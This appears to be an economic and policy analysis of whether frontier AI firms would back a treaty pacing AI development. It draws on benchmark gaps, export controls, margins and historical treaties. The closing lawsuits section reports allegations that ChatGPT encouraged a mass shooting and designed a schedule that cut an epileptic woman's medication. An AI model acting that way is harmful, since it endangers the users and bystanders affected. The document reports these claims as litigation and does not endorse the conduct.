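Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale. Six weeks after Amodei's essay, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied for first place on it, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, level with another Anthropic model. This was the closest Gemini had been to the frontier since February, so Google was probably further behind when Amodei wrote.

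The heads of all three rival firms agreed with Amodei within a day. Altman wrote that pacing had been "a primary topic of discussions" at OpenAI in recent weeks (Gupta, 2026, *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call*). Hassabis also agreed that day, according to Parekh. Musk replied only "Dario is right" (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*).

Musk's company, xAI, was clearly trailing. In November, Musk said that its unreleased Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, the International Business Times UK reported. But he predicted that Grok 5 would overtake Opus 5.5 within two or three months. A firm that expects to take the lead that soon has little reason to want the current leader stopped before then.

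Firms at the top, just behind and further back all gave the same answer, so their positions don't explain it. They also gave up nothing by answering. The firms known to have made real sacrifices are OpenAI and Anthropic, the two at the top, which is poor support for the theory that limits appeal mainly to firms that are behind.

The leaders may have been better able to afford it. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic had just had two consecutive profitable quarters. Amodei says he wants to be ahead because a leading company can set safety practices that others copy. In his November essay he conceded that "being ahead also accelerates the field", and said that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead. It is almost impossible for outsiders to tell whether a firm is protecting its lead for safety or for money.

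Two days before the essay, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia and a prominent dissenter, had argued against slowing down. Nvidia sells chips to most of the competitors, so a slower race would probably reduce its sales whoever was winning.

### How far behind Chinese models are

In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated that it was about 8 months behind the frontier. In July, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, DW described China as lagging by "just a few months". In October, Mantell and Stewart reported that the best open-weight model matched the cybersecurity scores of the top closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) described a gap of up to nine months.

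The index run by the independent tester Artificial Analysis shows a sharper change. On 8 December, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held all the top ten places, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47, which was 18 points behind Claude Fable 5.2. In January the gap had been 4 points.

Part of this increase comes from a change in the test. The new version gives 60% of the weight to unpublished questions, which are harder to train for, and 55% to complex agent tasks, which have exposed Chinese weaknesses in research and software engineering. But there also appears to be a real difference in progress, because in little more than a month the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1, widening the gap from 12 points to 18.

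The same lag in months also means a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's tests suggest, a model eight months behind the leader can complete tasks less than a quarter as long.

The gap in computing power is larger. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that about 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that a UN scientific panel, which looked only at the 500 largest AI supercomputers, put the shares at roughly 75% and 15%.

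In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) objects that none of this shows who "leads in AI". A country could have the best model for mathematics while its rival has better robots, more factories and more hospitals using AI. This matters to a state worried about military power, but less to a frontier AI firm, whose R depends mostly on whether customers would switch to a foreign model.

### A lead as a substitute for a treaty

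In *Against SURA* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander suggests that if governments never agree on a pause, safety-minded companies at the front could pause together for as long as their joint lead over the next company lasts. With a two-month lead, for example, they could spend two months on alignment research and release their systems just before a less careful rival caught up.

Amodei applied the same reasoning to countries, arguing that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party. A plan for slowing AI therefore also includes US measures to withhold chips and chipmaking equipment from China and crack down on smuggling. Amodei thought such measures could "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", as quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*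 (2026).

Before it called for pacing, Anthropic had already told the Senate that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap (Chhabra, 2025). However, some chips get past the export controls. Trade data suggest that about $3 billion worth reached China illegally through Malaysia, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

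On this reasoning, a treaty is less urgent when the national lead is large and becomes more urgent as the lead shrinks. The December figures therefore weaken this trigger for now. But even a nine-month lead is shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei wants for safety work, and using all of it would leave the United States with no lead. Only someone who expects the safety work to be quick could rely on the lead instead of a treaty.

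#### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and uses the answers as training data, without seeing the model's parameters.

On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, The Next Web reported. China's commerce ministry replied that the charge had no basis in fact or law. Chinese officials had defended distillation in July as a standard technique, Reuters reported in November. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington saw distillation as the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

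If the US official is right, American firms might not need China's agreement. The essay *America First* argues that if Chinese developers depend on copying public American models, slower American releases would slow them too, without a treaty. It calls this speculation and grants that Chinese laboratories pioneered techniques now central to American models. It also notes that American firms could release models more slowly without slowing their internal research as much. That would preserve their lead but do little for people who fear the unreleased models most.

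Export controls and limits on distillation appeal to an American firm because they provide part of R while adding little to C or G. Washington holds back the firm's foreign rivals while the firm carries on. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that Amodei wanted such restrictions to protect Anthropic from Chinese open-source models, which also compete on price. Even if Amodei is motivated only by safety, a company that can get its rivals restricted this way has less reason to accept a treaty that restricts everyone.

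### Terms for China

The firms keep bringing up China because a pacing treaty without it would make them bear G while their main foreign rivals carried on as before. Betz reported that Amodei would condition a pause on a verifiable freeze that includes China, and that he warned against delays by the United States alone.

But the firms differ widely on China's place in their plans. In May, Lehane wanted China inside OpenAI's proposed global body and said the United States could use its lead to get such a body built (Claims Journal). On this view, a lead is bargaining power worth using while it lasts.

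At the G7 lunch in June, Amodei reportedly told leaders that cooperation on frontier model access and chip trade should exclude China. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) attributes this to an anonymous source and compares the proposed coalition to "a kind of NATO for AI". In his published remarks, Altman spoke of "globally accepted standards for testing" and cooperation among nations, and did not name any country to exclude.

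By September Amodei wanted talks with China as well as chip controls. Parekh lists four possible agreements from his essay, in order of difficulty:

- A ban on using AI for biological weapons, which Amodei thought feasible.
- Testing before release through a global standards body, which would be hard to enforce.
- A speed limit on recursive self-improvement, modeled on the SALT arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union. He put this "just on the edge of possible", in Parekh's summary.
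- A full pause, which was unlikely any time soon.

The agreements that would slow AI the most are the ones Amodei thought least likely. The speed limit and the pause would be level 4 if inspectors could verify compliance.

Beijing criticized Amodei's essay. The commerce ministry took it as more evidence that Washington wants "technological hegemony" (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). The foreign ministry was milder, urging countries to cooperate and avoid fear-mongering and confrontation (ChinaTechNews, *China Pushes Back Against Anthropic CEO's Call to Curb Its AI*, 2026). This response came nine days before Altman and Amodei addressed the UN Security Council, where China can veto any binding resolution.

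China also has its own institution to promote. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, tentatively based in Shanghai. The American-led Pax Silica, a nonbinding initiative on chip and mineral supplies, had 24 signatories by then (Tanner and Kerry's figures). China's enthusiasm for global cooperation does not mean it would accept limits on its own developers.

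Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will never accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They want the United States to use "the threat of throttling" to bring China into a mutual deal. That threat works only if Washington would withdraw it once China signed. The Montreal Protocol worked this way, with trade restrictions on countries that did not join. Amodei wants to keep the export controls during the talks, and it is hard to see what China would gain by agreeing.

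Other treaties have offered their members more. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the IAEA reserves 13 of its 35 board seats for countries with advanced nuclear technology and helps its members use nuclear energy peacefully. China might value a similar seat in an AI body. The paper also notes that the United States once rejected a way of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because it might expose proprietary information. American AI firms could raise the same objection to foreign inspectors, so weak verification would not necessarily be China's fault.

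### The Washington Naval Treaty

In 1922 Britain signed a treaty that gave up its position as the world's strongest naval power, because it could no longer afford to stay ahead. Before the First World War, its policy had been to match the next two navies combined. By 1921 it still had more ships than the United States, but it was deep in debt, much of it to the Americans, who were building a fleet meant to be second to none.

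The treaty, which five powers signed in Washington that February, limited the total tonnage of their battleships and battlecruisers. The ratio was 5 each for Britain and the United States, 3 for Japan, and 1.75 each for France and Italy. With a few exceptions, the signatories also stopped building such ships for ten years. The Americans could probably have outbuilt Britain, but Congress had little wish to pay for the ships.

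Japan wanted 70% of the American tonnage but accepted 60% in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. American codebreakers had been reading its telegrams and knew it would settle. In return for the lower ratio, Britain and the United States agreed not to build new fortifications in much of the western Pacific, which made Japan safer than the ratio alone suggests. Many Japanese naval officers still resented the ratio. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would withdraw, and the treaty lapsed two years later.

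The treaty had no inspectors, but each navy could count the others' battleships, which took years to build and were hard to hide. Weight was easier to cheat on, and several governments later built cruisers heavier than they admitted. The naval race also moved to cruisers, because the treaty limited their size but not their number.

An AI version might limit computing power. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China agree on how many gigawatts of new data centers each may build, since recursive self-improvement needs huge amounts of new capacity. Large data centers are at least as visible as battleships. But the UN panel's figures put the present ratio at 5 to 1 in America's favor, far worse for China than the 5 to 3 that Japan came to reject. Washington would have to offer something valuable in exchange, as it did with the Pacific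 fortifications, and relaxing chip controls is the obvious candidate.

The United States is ahead and its firms can still raise money to stay there, so its position also differs from Britain's in 1921. This trigger would work as it did on Britain only if American firms could not pay for the next round of data centers, or if China could match them.

Even then, a government might want a ratio that its companies opposed. Private shipbuilders had no vote at the Washington conference and lost orders because of the treaty. When the naval powers met in Geneva in 1927 to discuss limiting cruisers, three American shipbuilders paid a lobbyist, William Shearer, who worked against an agreement. AI firms are in the same position and could lose business under a treaty that saved their government money.

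### DuPont's loss of share

DuPont had also lost customers before it supported a treaty, but it lost them because of the American aerosol ban, not because competitors had a better product. A company that loses customers to regulation has an obvious reason to want the same rule for everyone, while one that loses them to a better product may prefer to spend its money on research.

The nearest AI equivalent came in June 2026, when Washington cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's best models for about 20 days. European governments were already trying to depend less on American technology, and PYMNTS reported that the episode increased their fear of an American "kill switch". The cutoff was too short to cost Anthropic nearly as much as the aerosol ban cost DuPont. A longer cutoff, or an American law on pacing that drove foreign customers to Chinese models, would be much closer to DuPont's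 case.

DuPont's European rivals were also easier to bring into a treaty than China would be. They were based in allied countries, and DuPont only wanted assurance that the terms would not favor them. Amodei wants to keep China behind, and that goal is much harder to write into a treaty that China has to sign.

### Indicators of a changing lead

These readings are from early December 2026 unless the table gives another date.

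| Indicator | Present reading | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the American firms | Anthropic and OpenAI tied on Epoch AI's index in October; in November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 | R, G |
| What a trailing firm expects | Musk predicted in November that xAI would pass Claude Opus 5.5 within two or three months | R, G |
| US–China gap in time | Most estimates between 6 and 9 months | R, q |
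| US–China gap on the Artificial Analysis index | 18 points, up from 4 in January, partly because the test changed | R, q |
| Computing power | About 72% to 75% American and 10% to 15% Chinese | R |
| Leaks in export controls | About $3 billion of chips smuggled through Malaysia | R |
| Terms the firms offer China | Talks and narrow agreements, with chip controls kept | v |
| China's response | Hostile to the controls, favorable to cooperation in general | v |

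The capability indexes cover only models that outsiders can test. OpenAI and Anthropic both have stronger models that they have not released, so the firms know more about their leads than the rankings show. A firm that learned that a rival's unreleased model had overtaken its own might change its position on a treaty weeks or months before anyone else had reason to expect it from the indexes.

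## Commoditized models and shrinking margins

DuPont sold CFCs at poor margins for years before it accepted a limit on them. Frontier AI firms may face similarly poor margins, because cheaper rival models now come close to matching new ones within months. As rival products become interchangeable, buyers choose on price and margins shrink, a process called commoditization. This could make a firm more willing to accept a treaty, depending on whether the treaty limits the models the firm already sells or the ones it has yet to release.

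### How thin margins could change a firm's mind

A firm's margin is the share of its revenue left after costs. Gross margin subtracts only the cost of serving customers, which for an AI firm is mostly computing. Operating margin also subtracts the costs of research, training and staff.

A firm that earns little on a product gives up little when a rule restricts that product, so G falls. The firm may also want a rule that raises rivals' costs by making the market more expensive to enter, which adds to R. Open-weight developers would find some duties especially hard to meet because, once they have published a model, they can't monitor how people use it or take it back. OpenAI can do both with a model that runs on computers it controls. A rule could also take a cheap product off the market and leave buyers with a more expensive one, which would add to M.

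Thin margins don't always lead a firm to favor binding international rules. A firm with little profit can less easily afford audits and inspectors. And a firm losing customers to Chinese open-weight models could ask the US government to keep those models out of the American market, which would help it sooner than a treaty and cost it less.

### A model matched after 6 months, or after 18

As an invented example, suppose a firm spends $12 billion developing a model and sells it for 24 months. It earns a gross profit of $1 billion a month until a cheap rival matches the model. The firm then has to cut its price, and its gross profit falls to $200 million a month.

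| | Matched after 6 months | Matched after 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Gross profit before the match | 6 × 1 = 6 | 18 × 1 = 18 |
| Gross profit after the match | 18 × 0.2 = 3.6 | 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 |
| Development | −12 | −12 |
| **Profit** | **−2.4** | **+7.2** |

The firm breaks even if rivals need nine months.

A treaty might require the firm to withdraw this model after a year. If rivals had matched it at 6 months, the firm would lose 12 months at $0.2 billion a month, or $2.4 billion. If they needed 18 months, it would lose $7.2 billion. Fast commoditization would therefore cut the cost of this rule by two-thirds.

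A rule that delays the next model has the opposite effect. Suppose the firm has a successor ready at month 12 that would also earn $1 billion a month, and a treaty holds it back until month 18. If rivals need 18 months to match the old model, the delay costs the firm nothing, because the old model still earns $1 billion a month. If rivals match it at 6 months, the firm earns $0.2 billion a month during the delay instead of $1 billion, and forgoes $4.8 billion in total.

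The firm could get that money back if the treaty also slowed its rivals. If they needed 12 months instead of 6 to match the old model, the firm would earn the full amount for six more months and gain $4.8 billion. But it has to multiply that gain by v, the chance that verification works, and these rivals are mostly Chinese.

The Montreal Protocol capped a product that DuPont already sold, whereas pacing would delay AI firms' next models. Falling margins should therefore make these firms less worried about rules for existing models and more worried about pacing, unless they trust the treaty to hold back the developers of cheap models as well.

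### Falling prices

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarizes a study by the research group Epoch AI, which tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

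The cost of achieving a given benchmark score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by 66% a quarter, and about half as fast two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that firms may briefly charge a premium for new performance levels before competition and better technology drive the price down. That pattern would fit commoditization, though they caution that benchmark costs are an imperfect guide to what customers pay. Other estimates vary widely by task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study that found yearly declines of 24.5-fold on one mathematics benchmark and about 3-fold on another.

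The price gap between cheap models and the best ones available at the same time is also large. The research firm Rhodium Group found in September that completing one standardized task cost between $0.04 and $0.50 with most leading Chinese models and $2 to $4 with the top tier of Claude, according to Huxiu's *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* (2026). Developers usually pay by the token, a fragment of text. The Chinese company Z.ai said in August that it would charge $0.15 per million tokens that its open-weight GLM-5.3-Flash reads and $0.50 per million that it writes, Fortune (2026) reported.

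The price gap is narrower between mid-range models. *Inside China's AI Monetization Engine* puts the price of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 roughly 70% below that of Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 for output text and closer to 50% below for input text. Some Chinese developers have cut their prices by as much as 99% in six months, while at least one is betting that it can charge frontier prices (Zhou, 2026, *The Price of Intelligence*).

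None of this shows that margins are falling. Suppose a firm sells an answer for 10 cents that costs 5 cents to produce, and a year later sells it for 1 cent at a cost of half a cent. Its gross margin is 50% both times, though it has to sell ten times as many answers to earn the same gross profit. Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models are less of a threat than they appear because frontier models are also becoming cheaper to run at any given level of performance.

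### What happens to an open-weight developer

GLM-5.3-Flash is the clearest case of commoditization. On 26 August Z.ai published the model's weights and put it on OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can choose which company runs a model. Other companies were selling it within hours. There were 12 a day later and 26 by 15 September, eight of which charged less than Z.ai. Z.ai's share of the model's traffic on OpenRouter fell from 88% to 22% in 20 days, while total use of the model grew by 17%. These figures come from an Epoch AI study, which Zhang summarizes in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*. The study also estimates that DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models.

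Low prices do not always mean low margins. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek earns margins of 70% to 80% on its V4 models, because it has made them very cheap to run. Z.ai's gross margin on selling access to its models is much lower, but it rose from 18.9% in 2025 to 24.6% in the first half of 2026.

Some of these developers are now trying to charge for their models. Goldman thinks they could charge cloud platforms for hosting open-weight models (Dina, 2026, *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says*). Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 already requires a separate agreement with any company that sells access to models and has yearly revenue above $20 million. Zhang reports that Moonshot wants up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn from K3, and that Amazon will share revenue with Z.ai. Moonshot may not be able to enforce its licence, because American copyright usually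 requires a human author and an automated process produces a model's weights. If these arrangements work, the cheapest rivals will become more expensive, and this trigger will weaken.

### Anthropic's accounts

Falling prices have not yet done much visible damage to the leading American firms. *AI could end up too cheap to control* (2026) argued in July that strong, cheap Chinese models could make frontier AI a low-margin business. But two months later, Anthropic was taking in about $65 billion a year and OpenAI about $40 billion, while six leading Chinese companies together earned roughly a tenth of that combined amount from AI, according to Stewart.

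Anthropic's filing of 2 November gives the best evidence on margins. The company's revenue from July to September was $17.0 billion, compared with $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier, but it made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million. Anthropic particularly blamed $5 billion of computing rented on expensive short-term terms and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

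Excluding the donation charge and employees' stock, Anthropic's operating margin fell from 19% to 15%. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts on new models and customer discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. If customers had bought as much at the old prices, the extra revenue would have brought the margin back to about 18%. Although they would probably have bought less, and Anthropic may have been able to cut prices because its new models were cheaper to run, a $600 million reduction in one quarter is large enough to watch.

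Sacra, a research company, calculates that Anthropic's revenue was 1.72 times its spending on computing and infrastructure, down from 2.08 times the quarter before. It warns that this ratio is not a gross margin, because the spending covers more than serving customers.

The second quarter of 2026 was Anthropic's only profitable one in the past seven, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Only the adjusted figures show the two consecutive profitable quarters that Karpf credited it with in September. Still, Anthropic's second-quarter profit was well above the $559 million it had told investors to expect, a forecast reported in Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026).

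Anthropic had to rent extra computers at a high price to keep up with demand, whereas DuPont had too many factories. Anthropic's customers also aren't behaving like buyers of a commodity. Those it already had a year earlier were together spending about nine times as much, a net revenue retention of about 900%.

American businesses are trying cheaper models, but slowly. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Mozilla's technology chief compared using a frontier model for everyday work to "driving a Ferrari to Whole Foods". Yet among businesses that pay for AI through the finance company Ramp, the share paying for platforms that offer open-weight models rose only from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July (Fortune).

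This could change quickly if demand is weaker than expected. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to computing and infrastructure and must pay half of that before the end of 2030. If it had more computing capacity than its customers needed, it would have to cut prices to fill it, much as DuPont gave its large customers big discounts. But these commitments also make a slowdown more expensive, because a firm that pauses training saves little money if it must still pay for the computers. Its G therefore stays high unless it can use them to serve customers instead.

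When Anthropic asked in September to pace frontier AI development, its quarterly revenue was 12 times what it had been a year earlier, so falling margins can't explain the request.

### Looking for the substitute

DuPont needed limits on CFCs before it could sell substitutes at several times the price. An AI equivalent would be a product that few companies can make and that customers will buy only if a rule removes the cheaper alternative.

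A hospital or bank might pay extra for a model that an independent body had tested and certified. But if a treaty required every frontier model to pass the test, certification would add to each firm's costs without giving it an advantage over its main rivals. Firms could keep charging extra only if cheap models failed the test or their developers couldn't afford it, and the treaty barred sales of those models to such customers.

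A treaty restricting open-weight models would be much harder to enforce than the one on CFCs. Refrigerator makers needed new CFCs every year, so closing the factories that produced them was enough. An open-weight model is a file, and anyone who has it can keep using and copying it. The treaty could keep future models off the market, but firms would still have to compete with the free ones already published.

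**Audited access for sensitive uses** comes closer. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it broadly. Anthropic's researchers had used the model to find serious security flaws in every major operating system and browser (SiliconANGLE, 2026). A firm could charge vetted customers a high price for a model like this, but only until someone published an open-weight model that found flaws just as well. A treaty that banned such publication would protect the price, as the limits on CFCs protected the price of their substitutes.

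Some open-weight developers are already cautious about releasing their strongest models. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Z.ai's promise to publish the weights of GLM 5.4 only after "necessary safety hardening". If many developers voluntarily held back dangerous capabilities, frontier firms would have less need of a treaty to protect this market. The market's size is also hard to predict. Governments would be among the main customers, and they could demand low prices in return for the legal protection.

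**Safety services**, such as audits and monitoring, are the candidate for which law would most clearly create demand. In September, OpenAI endorsed two California bills, one to designate independent organizations that can assess AI risks and another to set standards for AI auditors (Lehane). But the auditors have to be independent, so most of the profit would go to other companies. Karpf doubts they would stay independent for long. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and he expects that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the people beside them will eventually apply for those jobs. Frontier firms could sell monitoring software to other developers, but that business would be small compared with selling the models.

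A more basic problem with the comparison to CFC substitutes is that an AI firm already has a more profitable product to replace the one its rivals have matched, namely its next model. Customers will pay more for a more capable model, so the firm doesn't need a treaty to create demand for it. In a 2025 review of its own research, Epoch AI found that the best open models able to run on a home computer's graphics chip trailed the frontier by a year or less, and concluded that firms would have to keep improving their models or compete on other services. A pacing treaty would restrict the new models that AI firms rely on to escape commoditization.

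So M is probably close to zero for a treaty on pace. It could be above zero for a narrower treaty that kept certain dangerous capabilities out of open-weight models, and a firm would most likely make money from such a treaty through audited access.

### The charge that safety rules protect incumbents

If a treaty could make cheap rivals less of a threat, critics have reason to ask whether that is its purpose. Karpf thinks Amodei's ideas are "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic", because they would make competitors adopt testing and auditing practices that Anthropic already has. Advocates of open models add that such rules would be hardest on developers who give their models away. Those developers earn nothing from most users to pay for compliance, and they cannot recall a model that fails a later test.

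Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, worries more about users. Only 39 countries have public cloud regions, and only 30 of those have the chips needed for AI. In many other countries, downloading a model is one of the few ways to use advanced AI without sending data to a foreign company. Gomes expects tight restrictions to deepen these countries' dependence on a few providers and to push other users towards smuggled chips and unsupervised models. Restrictions also might not remove the danger they target. Gomes cites experiments in which researchers weakened the safeguards of a closed OpenAI model with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents.

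Lehane replies that the duties should fall on a "handful of well-resourced laboratories", not on startups, small developers or researchers far from the frontier. He also wrote that safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name", and that most open models compete on cost, control and speed rather than at the frontier. OpenAI has signed a public letter supporting open weights. If Congress wrote the law this way, a small company selling a customized open model would have no new duties, and low-priced competition from open models would continue.

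This is a good answer to the charge today, but it may not remain one. Lehane wants rules based on capabilities, and in the same essay he predicts that open models will increasingly approach today's frontier. If a law sets a fixed capability threshold, the handful of laboratories above it in 2026 could become dozens of companies a year or two later, including many that publish their weights. Legislators could avoid that by raising the threshold as the frontier advances, but then the rules would not cover cheap models that can do what first made legislators worry about frontier models.

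Firms would have to choose between a moving and a fixed threshold in any treaty negotiation, and their choice would be some evidence of their motives. A moving threshold would spare most open-weight developers and do little for incumbents' profits. A fixed threshold would make more sense for a capability that stays dangerous however many people have it, such as helping to build a biological weapon. It would be hard to defend a firm against Karpf's charge if it wanted a low, fixed threshold for ordinary commercial abilities.

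### Indicators of falling margins

These are the latest readings available in early December 2026.

| Indicator | Latest reading | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score | Falling about 13-fold a year | G |
| Price of a standardized task | $0.04 to $0.50 for most leading Chinese models; $2 to $4 for the top tier of Claude | G, R |
| Anthropic's adjusted operating margin | 15% in the third quarter, down from 19% | G |
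| Revenue Anthropic lost to price cuts and discounts | About $600 million between the second and third quarters | G |
| Spending by Anthropic's existing customers | About nine times that of a year earlier | G |
| Ramp customers paying for open-model platforms | 6.1% of those that buy AI in July, up from 4.5% in January | G, R |
| Open-weight developers charging for their models | Licence terms for Kimi K3; a revenue-sharing deal between Amazon and Z.ai | R |
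| Spare computing capacity | None apparent at Anthropic, which is renting more at high prices | G |
| A product that needs a treaty to be profitable | None yet; restricted access to models such as Claude Mythos Preview comes closest | M |

Anthropic's margin fell mainly because computing capacity was scarce. The decline would be easier to interpret as a sign of commoditization if price cuts had caused it while computers sat idle. The company expects to replace its short-term rentals with cheaper long-term capacity. If its margin keeps falling after that, commoditization will be a much more likely explanation.

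## Liability and insurance

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI faced more than 50 lawsuits over harm to consumers, plus suits from nine American states. No frontier AI firm is known to have responded by asking for a treaty on who should pay for such harm. Tanker owners and reactor makers did want liability treaties for their own industries, and their reasons could come to apply to AI firms.

A firm that may be sued in many countries can't know which courts will hear the claims, what they will count as fault or how much they will award. A civil liability convention is a treaty that sets common rules for how states' courts handle one kind of damage. It usually names a single party that must pay even if it did nothing wrong, caps the amount and requires insurance up to the cap. A firm named as that party loses its best defense, that it was not at fault, but it can predict and insure its liability.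 In the model, what the firm saves from this predictability is part of L.

### Oil spills

On 18 March 1967 the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian-registered tanker carrying about 119,000 tons of crude oil, ran onto rocks off Cornwall and fouled British and French beaches. American law let the owner limit its liability to the value of what was left of the ship, one lifeboat worth $50. Britain and France eventually got £3 million, after British officials arrested a sister ship in Singapore.

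The old rules suited shipowners well, but coastal states were now likely to write new ones, each with its own limit or none. In January 1969 seven oil companies that owned tankers signed a voluntary compensation scheme, TOVALOP. It repaid governments for cleaning up spills, up to $100 per ton of the ship's size, with a maximum of $10 million per spill. In that year's treaty negotiations, owners and their insurers wanted liability only for owners at fault, a limit that the insurance market could cover, and a contribution from the companies whose oil was on board.

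The civil liability convention of November 1969 made shipowners liable for oil pollution damage whether or not they were at fault, with a few exceptions such as war. In return, it capped their liability at 2,000 gold francs per ton of the ship's size, up to 210 million francs (about $14 million). It also required owners of ships carrying larger oil cargoes to insure against this liability. A second treaty in 1971 made oil importers pay for some of the damage above the cap.

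The cap did not always limit liability. In 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz* spilled nearly twice as much oil on the coast of Brittany. The United States had not joined the convention, so French claimants sued the ship's parent company in Chicago and eventually won about $200 million.

### Nuclear reactors

In the 1950s American manufacturers such as General Electric and Westinghouse told Congress that they would not build reactors if a single accident could bankrupt them. A 1957 government study estimated that the worst accident could do $7 billion of damage, but private insurers would cover only $60 million. That year Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government money and capped total liability at $560 million.

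The manufacturers also wanted to sell reactors in Europe, where an American law could not protect them, so they pressed for similar terms there. The Paris Convention of 1960, which western European governments negotiated, put all liability on the plant's operator, even if a supplier's faulty part had caused the accident. It capped the operator's liability at the equivalent of $15 million, though a country could set a different figure of at least $5 million. The Vienna Convention of 1963, open to countries worldwide, also made the operator solely liable, and let each country choose a cap of $5 million or more. Both treaties required operators to carry insurance or other financial security.

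Victims could not sue the suppliers at all, so the suppliers got more than a cap on liability. AI developers might prefer this arrangement to the one for tankers. When a hospital runs a developer's model, the developer is in much the same position as a reactor supplier and could ask for a treaty that sends every claim to the hospital. That argument fails if the developer's own testing causes the damage, as in the attack on Hugging Face, because the developer is then also the operator.

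### Expected losses with and without a cap

Suppose a treaty doubles the chance that a firm must pay for an accident in a given year, because victims no longer have to prove fault, but caps each payment at $10 billion. Both figures are invented for illustration.

| Event | Without a treaty | With a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lawsuits | 100% × 0.5 = 0.5 | 100% × 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Serious accident | 5% × 20 = 1.0 | 10% × 10 = 1.0 |
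| Catastrophe | 0.5% × 400 = 2.0 | 1% × 10 = 0.1 |
| **Expected loss** | **3.5** | **1.6** |

The treaty saves the firm 1.9 a year, entirely by reducing its expected loss from a catastrophe. But a firm cannot lose more than it owns. If this one has assets of 100, a catastrophe costs it 100 rather than 400, and its expected loss without the treaty is 2.0 a year. The treaty then saves it 0.4 a year, or 4 over ten years, which happens to equal L in the earlier worked example.

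Bankruptcy already limits how much a firm can lose to damages claims, so a treaty capping liability would most benefit the firms with the most to lose. Google and Meta have large older businesses that a court could take, so they should want such a treaty more than OpenAI or Anthropic does, though there is no sign yet that they do.

A liability cap is also worth more to a company than the reduction in its average losses. An insurer may cover a loss of 10 but not one of 400, and investors will pay more for a company that no single accident can destroy.

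### The lawsuits against AI firms

*OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported in September that 30 of the suits were new and concerned a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Other plaintiffs say ChatGPT encouraged a mass shooting at Florida State University in 2025. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss that case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

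In October, the parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT designed the schedule she followed to reduce the medication keeping her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

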